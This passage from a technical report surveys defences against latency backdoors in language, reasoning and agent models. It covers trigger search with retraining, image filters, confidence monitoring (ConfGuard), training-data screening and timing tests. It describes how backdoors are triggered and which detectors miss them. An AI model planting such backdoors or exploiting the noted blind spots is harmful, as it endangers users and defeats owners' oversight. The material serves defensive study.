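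Some methods stop the reasoning early instead of waiting for a fixed budget to run out. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) explains that these methods interrupt the reasoning, ask for a tentative answer and use it to decide whether to stop. How well this would work against a latency backdoor probably depends on where the extra text is. BadReasoner adds redundant checks after the correct reasoning, so a tentative answer should already be right before most of the extra text appears. *BadThink* puts general remarks before the reasoning, so an early interruption would make the model answer before working on the problem, which might be good enough for an easy question but not for a hard one.

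### Searching a model for its trigger

Run-time limits leave the backdoor in place. An owner who wants to remove it first has to find it, which is sometimes easy. The deadlock backdoor changes only the numbers that represent its trigger token, so comparing the model file with the original should reveal it. That comparison doesn't help when the model has also been fine-tuned, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights too.

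Li and colleagues built a backdoor that makes models write long summaries when users ask for short ones, and developed a defence against it. The defence requires access to the model and 150 clean examples each of short and long summaries, but not access to the training data.

1. **Search for phrases that lengthen the output.** The method adds a candidate phrase z to the request for a short summary, or replaces the word "tersely" with it, and calculates

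   ΔL(z) = average of (length of the model's summary − length of the short reference summary).

The search tries every English token in the model's vocabulary, about 41,000 for Qwen3 and 53,000 for Gemma 3. It keeps the best ten, extends each by another token, and repeats until the score improves by less than 10%.

2. **Subtract a penalty for phrases that openly ask for length.** Words such as "expanded" and "detailed" lengthen the output of any model, so they say nothing about a backdoor. Li and colleagues look at the model's internal state after it has read the request. If a phrase changes that state in much the same direction as replacing "tersely" with "verbosely", it gets a high similarity value. The search then maximises

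   J(z) = ΔL(z) − λ × similarity(z),

   where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

3. **Compare the result with a threshold.** The method flags the model if the best phrase lengthens summaries by more than 220 tokens for lawsuits or 170 for news articles. To choose λ and the threshold, it fine-tunes ten copies of the suspect model, five on clean data and five with a known backdoor, and picks values that tell them apart. This works even if the original model is already poisoned.

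4. **Retrain on the recovered phrase.** The method inserts the phrase into the clean examples, leaves their normal answers unchanged, and briefly fine-tunes the model on them.

In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the word "expanded" lengthened news summaries by 240 tokens and "seriously" by 221, so a search for length alone ranked them 1st and 150th. Their similarity values were 0.124 and 0.073. With λ = 500, the similarity penalty lowers their scores to about 178 and 185, which moves "seriously" up to 7th place and "expanded" down to 100th.

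The lengths in this example are puzzling because, in the attack tests, the full trigger added only about 84 tokens to this model's news summaries, assuming its terse summaries were as long as the references. The search presumably used a different prompt or a higher output cap, so a threshold from one set-up may not suit another.

#### Results and cost

Li and colleagues tested ten poisoned models for each combination of model, dataset and trigger. The method flagged 8 to 10 of each ten, and wrongly flagged 0 to 3 of every ten clean models. In total, it caught 193 of 200 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 13 of 80 clean ones. Without the penalty, the search flagged every poisoned model but also 66 of the 80 clean ones.

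A false-alarm rate of 16% is still high if few models are poisoned. If one downloaded model in 100 had such a backdoor, then at these rates only about 6% of the models the method flags would be poisoned. An alarm would be a reason to investigate or retrain, but not proof of an attack.

Retraining worked well, reducing triggered summaries from 164–727% of the length of terse ones to 100–114%. In clean models, summaries prompted with the same phrase were 100–106% as long as terse ones. Li and colleagues measured these lengths with the attacker's actual trigger, although the method had retrained each model on the phrase it recovered from that model, which was sometimes incomplete. These results cover the triggers "seriously" and "Tell me seriously". For "briefly", Li and colleagues report detecting and recovering the phrase but give no lengths after retraining.

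The method needs a lot of computing time, measured here in scans of the whole vocabulary. One scan takes 15 to 20 minutes for the 12-billion-parameter model on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. Finding a three-token trigger takes the equivalent of 51 scans, and the ten test copies need another 210. The total of 261 scans takes about 65 to 87 hours on one card, or 6.5 to 9 hours on ten. Longer triggers take more scans because the search builds them one token at a time. By the paper's formula, a ten-token trigger would take 541 scans, not counting the test copies.

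#### Where the method may not work

All of these tests used short English triggers, and the defender knew how long the summaries normally were. The search covers only phrases in the model's vocabulary, so it can't find a visual trigger such as a reflection on a camera lens or a pop-up in a screenshot. A version for images would have to search possible visual patterns.

Reasoning models pose other problems. Scanning the vocabulary means generating text for every candidate, which would take much longer if each response had thousands of tokens. The method could also miss some triggers, because it penalises phrases that openly ask for length on the assumption that attackers avoid them. The trigger in *BadThink* asks the model to re-examine its reasoning carefully, which the method might treat as an honest request for more work. The method has not been tested on driving models or reasoning models,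 so we can't assume that it works on them.

### Filters, detectors and clean retraining

SlowBA is a harder case, because its trigger is visual and the defender doesn't know it. Li and colleagues tested seven defences on web pages:

| Defence | Increase in output length with the pop-up | Accuracy with the pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 359% | 49.3% |
| Mean filter | 357% | 49.5% |
| Median filter | 359% | 49.3% |
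| JPEG compression | 326% | 48.5% |
| 8-bit weights | 350% | 48.9% |
| Retraining on clean data | 275% | 54.4% |
| Spectral Signature | 351% | 49.3% |
| Beatrix | 375% | 50.1% |

The two filters blur or smooth the screenshot, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. These methods can destroy a faint pattern of altered pixels, but the pop-up is a large box with readable text. A filter strong enough to remove it would probably also remove the buttons and labels the agent needs. Storing the model's weights as 8-bit numbers makes them less precise, but this had little effect on the backdoor.

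Spectral Signature and Beatrix are established detectors that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal features. The paper reports how long the agent's responses were with each detector, but not how many triggered inputs or poisoned examples each detector caught. The results therefore show that the detectors didn't stop the attack, but not whether they detected any of it.

Retraining on clean data helped most, but it only reduced triggered responses from 4.6 to 3.75 times the length of normal ones. This reduction may be due to chance, since it is about as large as the random variation between training runs noted earlier.

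Retraining worked much better on the summarisation models, bringing their triggered outputs almost back to normal, probably because the training examples paired the recovered trigger with short answers. Screenshots without the pop-up do not teach the agent to respond differently to it. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but it fits how both backdoors were trained. It suggests that an owner who already suspects a particular kind of pop-up could retrain the agent on examples that pair that pop-up with short responses.

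### Text that the model is too sure of

A monitor can also look for signs of a backdoor while the model writes. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses the model's confidence in each token to do this. When a model writes ordinary text, it often has several reasonable ways to continue, so its confidence drops every few words. When a poisoned model reproduces a fixed planted text, it has learned only one continuation and is nearly certain of every token, a pattern the researchers call "sequence lock".

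Repetition in training makes the model highly confident in the attacker's text. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples with the same text and training passes through the data three times, the model sees that text 3,000 times but each clean example only three times. ConfGuard raises an alarm and stops the output when the model gives ten tokens in a row a probability above 99%. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which many commercial services provide.

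Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models and three datasets with five kinds of trigger. Averaged over the triggers, it caught 94 to 99.8% of the planted outputs and wrongly flagged 1.4 to 18.6% of clean ones. It increased the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. Two older defences, ONION and CleanGen, increased it to 10.94 and 13.12 seconds, which makes them poor choices against an attack meant to cause delay.

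The backdoors in these tests made models output a fixed text such as a command or a web address. They weren't latency backdoors, and the researchers capped outputs at 50 tokens. Whether ConfGuard would detect the attacks described earlier is therefore a matter of inference:

| Backdoor | Extra text | Should sequence lock appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection attack | A fixed story or notice | Probably |
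| *BadThink* | The same long passage for every problem | Probably |
| P-DoS with repetition | Regular repeated text | Probably, once the pattern is established |
| BadReasoner | Checks that vary with the problem | Probably not reliably |
| Long summaries | Details from the document | Probably not |
| SlowBA | Descriptions of the current screen | Probably not reliably |

When it works, this method could react much sooner than a cap. In the driving example, the model would have produced its first token and ten highly confident ones after it by about 0.5 seconds. The system would still need a fallback or a second way to get the answer, but it would have 1.4 seconds left before the 1.9-second deadline.

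Longer outputs could cause more false alarms, because they give the model more chances to write ten predictable tokens in a row. If 5% of clean 50-token outputs set off the alarm, and each further 50 tokens carried the same independent risk, about 40% of clean 500-token outputs would set it off. Driving models might be especially prone to this, since their reasoning about traffic is often formulaic. Answers shorter than ten tokens, such as "Going ahead", couldn't set off the alarm.

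### Screening the training data

Anyone who has the training data can look for altered examples before training starts. Length is an obvious check, since a long story before a one-word answer stands out. The methods in this part are based on how the attackers altered their data and would need testing to find their success rates.

Any comparison of answer lengths has to take the request into account. In the summarisation attack, the altered answers are as long as the genuine long summaries in the same data, so they would look normal in a list of all lengths but about five times too long among answers to terse requests.

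Grouping requests by their exact wording wouldn't catch the "briefly" version, because every request with that word has a long answer and none stands out. A person would have to notice that the answers don't fit the request. Reading a random sample is less reliable at this poisoning rate than in the driving experiment. With 2% of the terse examples altered, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one altered example, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

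Short planted texts need another check. The update notice in the reflection attack is only about ten words long, but it appears at the start of many unrelated answers. Counting repeated openings would find both this notice and a fixed story. Planted text that varies between examples would need a length check or a human reader.

None of this helps a buyer who receives only the finished model. SlowBA's second training stage also has no example answers to inspect, so a reviewer would need to read the reward code. A bonus there for longer answers when a pop-up appears would be easy to notice.

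### Acceptance tests that measure time

Before deploying a model, its owner can test whether its answers arrive in time. For every input, the test should record accuracy, the number of output tokens and the time until a usable answer arrives. It is useful to count a correct answer as a failure if it arrives after the deadline, as Dong and colleagues did when testing screen-operating agents.

A simple alarm could use the threshold in *BadThink* and flag outputs longer than twice the median length of clean outputs. It would also flag some legitimate answers to difficult questions, so a tester should compare lengths on similar tasks.

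Such tests can find a backdoor only if an input activates it. If a trigger appears in one road scene in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random scenes has less than a 10% chance of including it. Testers can improve the odds by adding plausible triggers, such as reflections, pop-ups and different ways of asking for a short answer, but they can't cover every phrase or object an attacker might choose.

Testers can still check how a car responds to delay without knowing the trigger. In a simulator or on a closed track, they can delay the model's answer by five seconds and check whether the timeout fires, the fallback starts and the car stops before the obstacle. They should also withhold the answer completely and repeat the delay several times in a row, because a real trigger may stay in view. The same tests cover delays caused by a busy server or a lost network connection.
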